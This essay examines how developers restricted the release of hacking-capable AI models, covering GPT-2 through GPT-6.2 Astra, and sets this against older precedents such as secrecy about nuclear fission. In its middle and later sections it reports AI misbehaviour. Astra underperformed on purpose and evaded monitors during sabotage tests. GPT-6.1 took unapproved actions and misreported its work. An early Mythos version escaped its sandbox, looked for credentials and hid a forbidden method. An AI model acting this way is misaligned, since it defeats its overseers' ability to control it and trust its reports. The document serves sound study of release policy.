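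Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, studied how long this protected period should be. They point out that its length affects how quickly the maker produces a repair and how good the repair is. This complicates Commey's formula, which treats the defenders' speed m as fixed. If defenders work faster when they have a deadline, a shorter period may lose less protection than the formula implies, and an open-ended one may give them a reason to put off the work.

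Disclosing flaws has worked fairly well for software, and Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain why in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. A maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the same flaw, so secrecy does little to stop them. These factors affect the offence-defence balance, which is the relative ease of attacking and defending.

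Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Instructions for enriching uranium help someone build a bomb but not a better shelter from one.

Shevlane and Dafoe worried that AI would often be more like the locks than like software. They described criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can remove. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, in a significant fraction of cases, do security more harm than good.

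Shevlane and Dafoe were writing in 2020, before AI models could break into computers. When a model's dangerous capability is finding software flaws, the precedent of software disclosure fits better than they expected it to fit AI in general, because software is the one kind of target that defenders can repair easily. The fit is still imperfect, because a researcher who discloses a flaw gives the maker what it needs to fix that flaw, while a developer that publishes a model gives everyone a tool for finding flaws in any program, including those that nobody maintains any more.

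Their account of who gains from publication also agrees with Commey's. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but unable to discover it themselves. Publishing a model's weights widens this zone to include people who could never have paid to train the model.

The two papers disagree about whether to count substitutes from other developers. Commey treats a competitor's release as one of the ways attackers obtain a capability, so it raises s and weakens the case for withholding. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude the argument that somebody else will publish soon anyway, and want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Commey's approach better predicts what one developer's restraint would achieve. But if every developer reasons this way, each can justify its own release by pointing to the others'. Developers' estimates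 of marginal risk have the same weakness.

### How quickly repairs reach users

Publishing a software patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone who has not yet installed the patch is then in more danger than before, so the strength of the precedent depends on how quickly people install patches.

The Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested this. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 access to changes in Firefox's public code that had not yet reached users. The model picked out the security fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, taking 12 to 48 hours and costing about $1,000.

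Faster updates would have stopped this attack, but in every case the model also needed an unpublished flaw to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after hearing from the researchers. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed.

The window formula, now with time counted in days and no end date, gives a rough estimate of how much update speed matters. Suppose attackers need one day on average to turn a published repair into an attack. Someone who installs updates after a week on average has a one in eight chance of being protected first. The chance rises to one in two for someone who takes a day on average, and to four in five for someone who takes six hours.

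Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in December 2026 to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also told them to take offline any old systems they cannot scan, patch or monitor properly. For such systems m is close to zero, so no window will protect them.

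The number of vulnerabilities found is therefore a poor measure of a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used early access to the model Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But m depends on how many users had installed the repairs by the time attackers had a similar model.

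### How far open-weight models trail

The attackers' rate s is no easier to observe, because spies and criminals don't announce when they obtain a capability. But researchers can measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, after which anyone with the hardware has a substitute.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most direct measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

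The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or taking a program apart to see how it works, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. One of these is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the longer tests less because it has only a few of them.

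The substitutes were also cheap. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Low prices matter most to opportunistic attackers, who cannot afford more expensive options.

That month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested another open model, Kimi K3, and found a much wider gap in some respects (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws are all in the engine that runs code in Chrome, the best closed models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed one attempt in ten.

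GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap within weeks. When Anthropic ran the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 143 days before Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 on a broader index of hacking ability.

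In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attacks, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). In a separate test of finding flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code, the model drew on code it remembered in about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. It may therefore be worse at finding flaws in unfamiliar software, such as a program that a company wrote for its own use. Closed models also draw on remembered code, so it is unclear whether correcting for this would make the lag longer or shorter.

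Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with the models' safeguards switched off, both broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger security than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. How long open models will take to reach this level is unknown, and AISI measured their lag in July, before the newest jumps in ability.

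### From a lag to a substitution rate

If the lag is treated as the average wait in the window formula, four to seven months gives a rate s of between 3 and about 1.7 a year. With defenders at the baseline speed of m = 2.5 and a six-month window, the chance of success is then between 0.43 and 0.52. The 2025 lag of six to ten months would have given 0.50 to 0.57. On this reckoning, the recent narrowing lowers defenders' chances, but a head start still helps them.

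Commey argues that the lag and the substitution rate are different quantities. Some attackers will gain the capability sooner, by stealing weights, buying hosted access through intermediaries or training a model on a closed model's answers. Others will take longer because they lack the hardware or skill to use what they download. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its Kimi K3 model.

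Assuming a constant rate also affects the result, because it gives attackers a fair chance of finding a substitute in the first few weeks. That is plausible for theft but much less so for a rival's next model. If the attackers' only route is an open-weight release that arrives exactly five months after the closed model, defenders at the baseline speed have a 0.65 chance of finishing first. Their chance is 0.47 if attackers instead find a substitute at a constant rate, with an average wait of five months, and the window lasts six months.

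An open-weight release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey's equations leave out such shared events because they treat the two groups' searches for a substitute as independent, but these releases are probably the most common way for either group to get one. Where they are the main way, attackers gain an advantage only if they put the new model to use faster than defenders do.

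Whether attackers then do much harm is a separate question. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. Lambert had pointed out that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert became less confident but still expected a difficult period of repair more than a collapse.

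The evidence from September and October is inconclusive. The October disclosures show that people were finding many flaws, which also happens early in a successful defence. The quiet September can't show that an April release would have been harmless, because defenders had been able to use Mythos Preview for five months by then.

Because m and s are both so uncertain, a developer has little basis for choosing the length of a window in advance. Commey recommends tying public release to what defenders have finished, such as testing repairs and protecting systems, and reviewing the decision if a new open-weight model appears or running costs fall sharply. A developer could then end a window early if attackers already had a substitute, or extend it if repairs were late and attackers still had no substitute.

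## Choosing who gets access: decisions from GPT-2 to GPT-6.2 Astra

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it was unsure how to describe the risk of misuse. It published the weakest version and withheld the stronger ones. Developers of later models have had much better tests of what a model can do, but they have still had to decide what access to give without knowing how much harm a delay would prevent.

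| Model | Main worry | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Published four sizes over nine months, smallest first |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Turning software flaws into working attacks | Gave it to selected defenders, then released a public model of the same class in June |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking ability that grew faster than expected | Gave it to security partners, then published the weights after two weeks |
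| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical rating for cybersecurity | Released it in phases, with safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Exceeding its authorisation and reporting poorly on its work | Held it back |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Critical rating for cybersecurity | Released it with tighter limits on hacking requests |

### GPT-2: four sizes over nine months

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI made four versions with different numbers of parameters. It released the smallest, with 124 million, in February 2019, then a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

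*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. Larger versions tended to write more coherently, so OpenAI planned to learn from each size before publishing the next. This works only if the risks of a small model indicate those of a larger one. That was a reasonable assumption for fluency, which improves fairly steadily with size.

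Four research institutions could study the largest version of GPT-2 before its public release. They either signed a non-commercial agreement to receive the model or generated text with it through a secure interface. This was an early form of trusted access. OpenAI found that each agreement took extensive negotiation.

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's writing. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, OpenAI reported that August. A person had picked out some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work. The result therefore applies to GPT-2 with a human editor, which is probably the more realistic threat, and is weaker evidence of what the model could do at scale with nobody checking.

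The Cornell team also found that larger models brought diminishing returns in fooling readers. This weakens the case for holding back the full model after August. If the 774-million-parameter version was already nearly as convincing, the last stage of the delay protected readers very little.

The other hope was to detect machine-written text. OpenAI thought a useful detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but the available methods reached only the low to mid 90s and did worse on text from fine-tuned models. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so more than four in five of the posts it flags were written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990.

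OpenAI also monitored public forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. OpenAI suspected that media coverage of its February announcement had prompted this discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If so, its warning had drawn attention to the model among the people it wanted to keep from using it.

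The monitoring could not detect much of what skilled groups were doing. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed actors are hard to observe, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

### The charges against OpenAI

Some researchers welcomed the delay as a sensible precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

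The complaint about replication proved largely right, but it took longer than one might expect. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large, but nobody had published a model of GPT-2's full size. A student at the Technical University of Munich had planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University then published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible.

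OpenAI conceded that motivated people could reproduce the results whatever it decided, but argued that the nine months had given researchers time to study the risks and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read. OpenAI also pointed to others who had become more careful. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator GROVER in stages, and the company Hugging Face kept back some of its models.

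This is a fair answer to the criticism that the delay was futile, since a temporary delay can still be worthwhile. It responds less well to the criticism that OpenAI was seeking publicity, because the same announcement can be prudent and also attract attention. The nine months of work with outside partners are evidence that OpenAI took the risk seriously, but they cannot establish its motives.

OpenAI cited minimal evidence of misuse as one reason for publishing the full GPT-2 model. Several explanations fit that lack of evidence equally well. The delay may have worked, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Misuse may have happened where OpenAI could not see it, or people who wanted to spread falsehoods may have found human writers cheap enough. To show that the delay helped, one would need evidence that somebody used the time to build a defence. Detection should have benefited most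 from the extra time, but OpenAI's August detection figures still fell well short of its own target.

Few developers copied the staged release. According to The Decoder, the industry instead settled on a routine in which a company tests a model, adds safeguards and then launches it. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a programming interface and kept control of the weights. Jack Clark, who had explained the GPT-2 decision to the US Congress as OpenAI's policy director, left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic.

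### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' programme

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Anthropic worried most about the next step, turning a flaw into an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. On a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the ability to build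 complete attacks as a main reason for the limited release.

The jump also shows why GPT-2's method would have been a poor guide here. A developer that released Opus 4.6 and watched for trouble would have learned almost nothing about the exploits the model's successor could write.

Anthropic's decision to hold the model back did not stem from any requirement of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to safeguards for dangerous capabilities, according to a footnote in its *System Card* (2026). Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, from misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) and from automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The card covered hacking in a separate section, outside those assessments.

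So the most cautious release decision Anthropic had made until then was discretionary. That may be reassuring, because the company did more than its policy required, but no rule would have stopped it from deciding differently, for instance if a competitor had been about to launch.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of a general release. The project gave defenders access for cybersecurity work only. The Decoder lists eleven partners, including two security firms, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

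These partners were a sensible first choice because one fix by Apple or the Linux Foundation can protect an enormous number of people. Most were also firms that could already afford good security. The donations and additional places gave some help to the volunteers who maintain free software, but those outside the programme had to wait.

### Whether the warning was marketing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", a charge similar to the one OpenAI had faced over GPT-2. OpenAI later restricted access to a cybersecurity model of its own. This suggests that OpenAI came to see a real risk in offering such a model to everyone, though it does not prove Altman wrong about Anthropic's motives.

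The evidence was also better than in 2019. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but "in this case I expect their caution is warranted".

Maintainers of widely used software had noticed a change before the announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said that security reports written with AI had recently gone from obviously wrong to good. These reports came from AI tools in general, so they are better evidence of progress across the field than of anything about Mythos Preview.

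Within weeks, a rival had at least partly caught up. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end. Anthropic's restraint could therefore delay only people who would not have got a similar ability from OpenAI. But GPT-5.5's weights were not public, so OpenAI still decided who could use it and on what terms. GPT-5.5's release was thus a much smaller loss of control than the Brown group's replica of GPT-2, which anyone could download.

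### How much the head start achieved

Anthropic said in its April announcement that over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, according to a summary on the technology site daily.dev. That is unsurprising on the first day of a programme, since the software's makers had only just begun to learn of the flaws. The figure is a baseline for the later results.

Fasano and colleagues reported in September that 10,000 or more vulnerabilities had been found, but they didn't count repairs, so their figure can't be compared with the one from April. It would be useful to know how many users had a repaired version by June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, and by the end of August, when a comparable model became free to download.

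The slow part seems to have been the human work of checking each report, writing a repair and making sure it didn't break something else. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was already spending hours a day on AI-generated reports that spring. A programme that helps maintainers find flaws faster without providing more people to fix them may increase the backlog. Of Anthropic's commitments, the $4 million in donations was the most likely to pay for those people, but it was small next to the $100 million in credits for using the model.

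Anthropic had planned from the beginning to widen access. It intended to test and refine new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before releasing models as capable as Mythos Preview. In June, about two months after the announcement, it launched Fable 5 for the public, with safeguards, and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations, without the cybersecurity safeguards.

Defenders kept some of their advantage after the June launch. Most of the public could use the model's general abilities, such as writing software, but safeguards restricted its hacking ability. The size of the remaining head start depended on how well those safeguards worked, and the government's forced withdrawal of both models later that month showed that officials were not satisfied.

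Whether a wave of attacks followed is weak evidence about Glasswing's effect, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with open access in April. Other things also changed over the same period, including the arrival of GPT-5.5 and the spread of ordinary updates. A fairer test would compare how quickly serious flaws were repaired, and how often attackers exploited them first, in similar software inside and outside the programme. Even that comparison would need care, because the vetted partners chose what to scan, and well-run projects may have been both more likely to join and quicker to repair flaws.

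### GLM-5.3: a two-week delay before open weights

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it borrowed some of Glasswing's language but challenged its main idea. The Chinese company said it would share the model with selected partners first and publish the weights about two weeks later. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote. It promised an "open shield" and argued that developers of free software and small security teams should have advanced tools too.

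Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing a model's weights. Wagner had an interest in the matter, because Concordia AI wrote its risk framework for open models with Z.ai, but whether there was a precedent is a question of fact.

Z.ai had some evidence that its models helped defenders. It claimed they had found more than 2,400 security flaws in software including the Linux kernel, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. That offer was more useful to a volunteer whom Anthropic had not selected than a programme for large companies.

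Z.ai said GLM-5.3's hacking ability had grown faster than it expected, but the growth was only partly an accident, because the company had let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai was surprised by how much the model also improved at exploiting flaws. A developer that trains a model for one side of a dual-use capability should probably plan its release on the assumption that the model will gain the other side too.

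Z.ai said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work, train the model to reject malicious tasks, and limit its most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. Only the training stays with the weights when someone downloads them. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

The trained refusals often failed. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had a different release policy to defend. But the security company Irregular got a similar result with the officially released version of GLM-5.3, which refused none of the tasks in 13 attack scenarios, according to Help Net Security.

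The model's page on Hugging Face lists about 410,000 downloads in a single month and 37 compressed versions that need less powerful hardware. This is not a count of users, since one person or automated system can download a model many times, but there are still far too many copies for anyone to recall.

Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat, citing the government tests in which another open model, Kimi K3, never achieved the most serious kind of break-in. Those results were a reasonable basis for worrying less about Kimi K3, but they were little evidence about GLM-5.3, which built complete attacks on the same benchmark.

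Two weeks is long enough to run tests and warn the makers of some vulnerable software, but it leaves very little time for repairs to reach users. The delay would have been most useful if Z.ai had been prepared to cancel the release after a bad result. Z.ai named an approximate date in advance and kept to it, so outsiders have little way of knowing what result would have changed its mind.

### GPT-6 Astra: public access at the highest rating

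By September 2026 OpenAI had a model with a Critical cybersecurity rating, the highest in its framework. In April Anthropic had withheld a model from the public because of a similar ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in phases from 3 September, calling it the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

OpenAI's case for doing so rested on its safeguards. The company trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, including ones spread over long sessions, and retested it against techniques that had worked on earlier models. When OpenAI's systems flag a user as high risk, the model refuses a broader range of dual-use requests. This is a compromise between public and trusted access, because everyone can use the model but some users face more refusals. It depends on OpenAI flagging the right people, and an attacker who opens a new account and seems innocent may be hard to distinguish from a student.

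OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do on its own. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But OpenAI found that Astra had become harder to monitor. When researchers told it to, it could do badly on a test without being noticed, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

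A model that misbehaves half as often is safer if monitors catch the same share of its misbehaviour as before, but the advantage shrinks if they catch a smaller share. The drop in flagged misbehaviour might also be partly due to monitors missing more of it. OpenAI attributes the evasion mostly to tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and Astra was also less likely to cross security boundaries in other tests. This makes it more plausible that Astra is safer, but doesn't settle the question.

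The release shows that a model rated Critical can still be made available to the public. It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were good enough. The UK AI Security Institute's later tests of Astra with the safeguards off confirm how much depends on those safeguards, but they do not measure how often attackers get past them.

Releasing in phases helps with this only if OpenAI can learn something between phases. Failed jailbreaks and mistaken refusals show up quickly in a company's records, but a successful intrusion may take months to discover, and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used. A short interval between phases is therefore more likely to reveal faults in the safeguards than serious misuse.

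### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2: a model held back and a model restricted

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model took actions that nobody had approved and reported poorly on its work.

Vetting users would have done little about either problem. A trustworthy hospital security team can still suffer if a model changes systems it was told to leave alone. Poor reporting makes this worse, because the team relies on the model's account to find out what happened. With GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, the developers mainly asked who would misuse the model. The problem with GPT-6.1 was the model's own behavior, and the remedy was to train it further or contain it.

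The decision is some evidence that OpenAI's reviews can stop a launch. It is stronger evidence than a policy document, because the company gave up something it presumably wanted. But it gave up little, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, customers still had a very capable model to use while they waited, and a successor followed within about two months. Withholding a model would be harder for a company that has nothing else to sell, or whose competitor has just moved ahead.

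The fault in GPT-6.1 was found before customers depended on the model, when it was easiest to correct. The absence of a disaster does not prove that holding the model back prevented one, because releasing it might have caused only minor trouble.

GPT-6.2 came out in November with tighter limits on cybersecurity requests, which also hinder legitimate work. This problem is inherent in dual-use abilities, because a defender often has to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will make time to fix it, and a request for help with that can look the same as an attacker's. Only a small approved group gets the less restrictive version, so the limits mainly burden honest users outside that group, such as independent researchers and small companies.

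Anthropic moved in the other direction that month, with far fewer requests blocked in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with the previous version. We can't judge whether a company's limits are well placed from the number of requests it blocks, or from a fall in that number. We would need to know what share of the blocked requests were harmless, what the blocked users did instead, and how much harmful work still got through. Specialists can estimate the first by reviewing a sample. The others are much harder to estimate, because a defender who gives up and an attacker who switches to GLM-5.3 both disappear from the developer's records.

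### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that withholds a model usually keeps using it internally. Anthropic's staff started working with an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. A model may be used internally for a time before its release, or it may stay internal because the developer considers it too risky or too valuable to share.

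Anthropic was worried that Mythos Preview might damage the company's own systems, so it reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. It had never held such a review before. The early version passed, but Anthropic later described problems in its safety processes that it had found only after using the model internally.

Some of the incidents were serious. The Decoder reports that one early version escaped a restricted test environment, gained internet access and posted details on public websites of how it had done so. Another searched for login credentials. In a third case, the model reached an answer by a forbidden method and then tried to make the result look less accurate to avoid suspicion.

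Anthropic found such behaviour less often in the final version than in Opus 4.6 and considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide who is more careful than a beginner but takes clients to more dangerous places. The comparison also fits internal use. Staff tend to give a new model difficult work and broad access early on, so each mistake can do more harm, and the total damage can rise even if mistakes become rarer.

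OpenAI had tightened its procedures by the time it released GPT-6 Astra. The model had to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before OpenAI could use it internally. OpenAI also isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of its weights and monitored complete records of its work, including its written reasoning. These measures guard against harm that could happen inside the company, whereas in 2019 OpenAI was concerned about what outsiders would do with GPT-2.

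In November 2026, keeping models for internal use became a public controversy. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The early incidents with Mythos Preview support this, since all of them happened while the model was closed to the public.

The strongest argument for internal use is that there are few users and the developer can see what they do and stop it. This protects against ordinary criminals. It protects less against a model that acts without authorisation, especially one that is also good at evading monitors, as Astra was in some tests. Outsiders must also rely on what the company tells them, because they cannot try the model themselves.

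A company can reduce that dependence by publishing the evidence without releasing the model. Anthropic wrote a full system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it had not made generally available, and let outside groups, including government bodies, test the model. But the card came out in April, after six weeks of internal use. Outside testers would need access no later than the staff to influence how a company uses a model on its own systems.

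## Precedents where knowledge was held back: fission, recombinant DNA, encryption and H5N1

Nobody can yet say how much the delays of 2026 achieved, because they are recent and most of the developers' records are private. Older attempts to hold back knowledge left archives, court rulings and long arguments among historians. Four of the best documented concern nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, encryption software and two papers on bird flu.

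### Nuclear fission: Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms with neutrons. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further atoms in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists disliked the idea and thought his proposed reaction wouldn't work.

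Using letters and interviews, *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs how Szilard responded to the discovery of fission. When the news reached New York in January 1939, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

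On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He explained the danger and said he might send a cable later if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

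The Columbia group had found the same thing. It sent its papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

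Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his group needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A press report made things worse by suggesting that a group in Washington had already announced the French discovery, when that group had seen a different and harmless kind of neutron.

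The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, published in 1945, gives a simpler account. It attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that reached *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement, and it includes Fermi among those behind the early efforts at restriction. But the correspondence that Weart used shows Fermi resisting secrecy at almost every step.

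In April, during the attempt at secrecy that failed, the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true average is about 2.5). Weart credits this paper with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. This is the clearest sign in the episode that a single publication could make a difference.

### The censorship of 1940

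American physicists had more success the following year. In February 1940 Szilard held back his calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and their result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually took Szilard's side.

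In late May Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for fission, later named plutonium. But on 15 June *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley describing the first step of that process. They had not seen its connection with fission.

Protests over this paper helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, set up a review system. Journal editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing, and his committee circulated them by post and advised whether to print them. A limited number of researchers could still read the papers the committee held back, and Breit promised authors that their work would eventually be published with its original date. Compliance was voluntary, but the Smyth Report calls the arrangement very successful, and it was still nominally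 in effect in June 1945.

The scientists who withheld their papers lost mainly credit and time. Szilard had foreseen this and proposed a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publishing before they were established. One of the first papers on plutonium, dated January 1941, did not appear until 1946. In March of that year, the physicist Edward Condon agreed in a letter that more delay "would do actual harm in interfering with research progress unnecessarily" (reproduced by APS News, 2024). He still wanted to check every possible way before publication, because of what he called spy scare hysteria.

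### Whether the graphite secret misled Germany

Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite, a form of carbon, and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, a rare form of water that they never had enough of. In Weart's view, Fermi's result would have shown that Bothe was wrong.

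Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reanalysed the measurements and came to a different conclusion. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron as an area, here in millibarns. One German calculation put the highest workable value for carbon at 7.8 millibarns, and Bothe's graphite measured 9.2. Bothe and Fermi had both used a figure for how carbon scatters neutrons that was about a fifth too low. Correcting it gives 7.7 for Bothe's graphite, only just below the workable limit.

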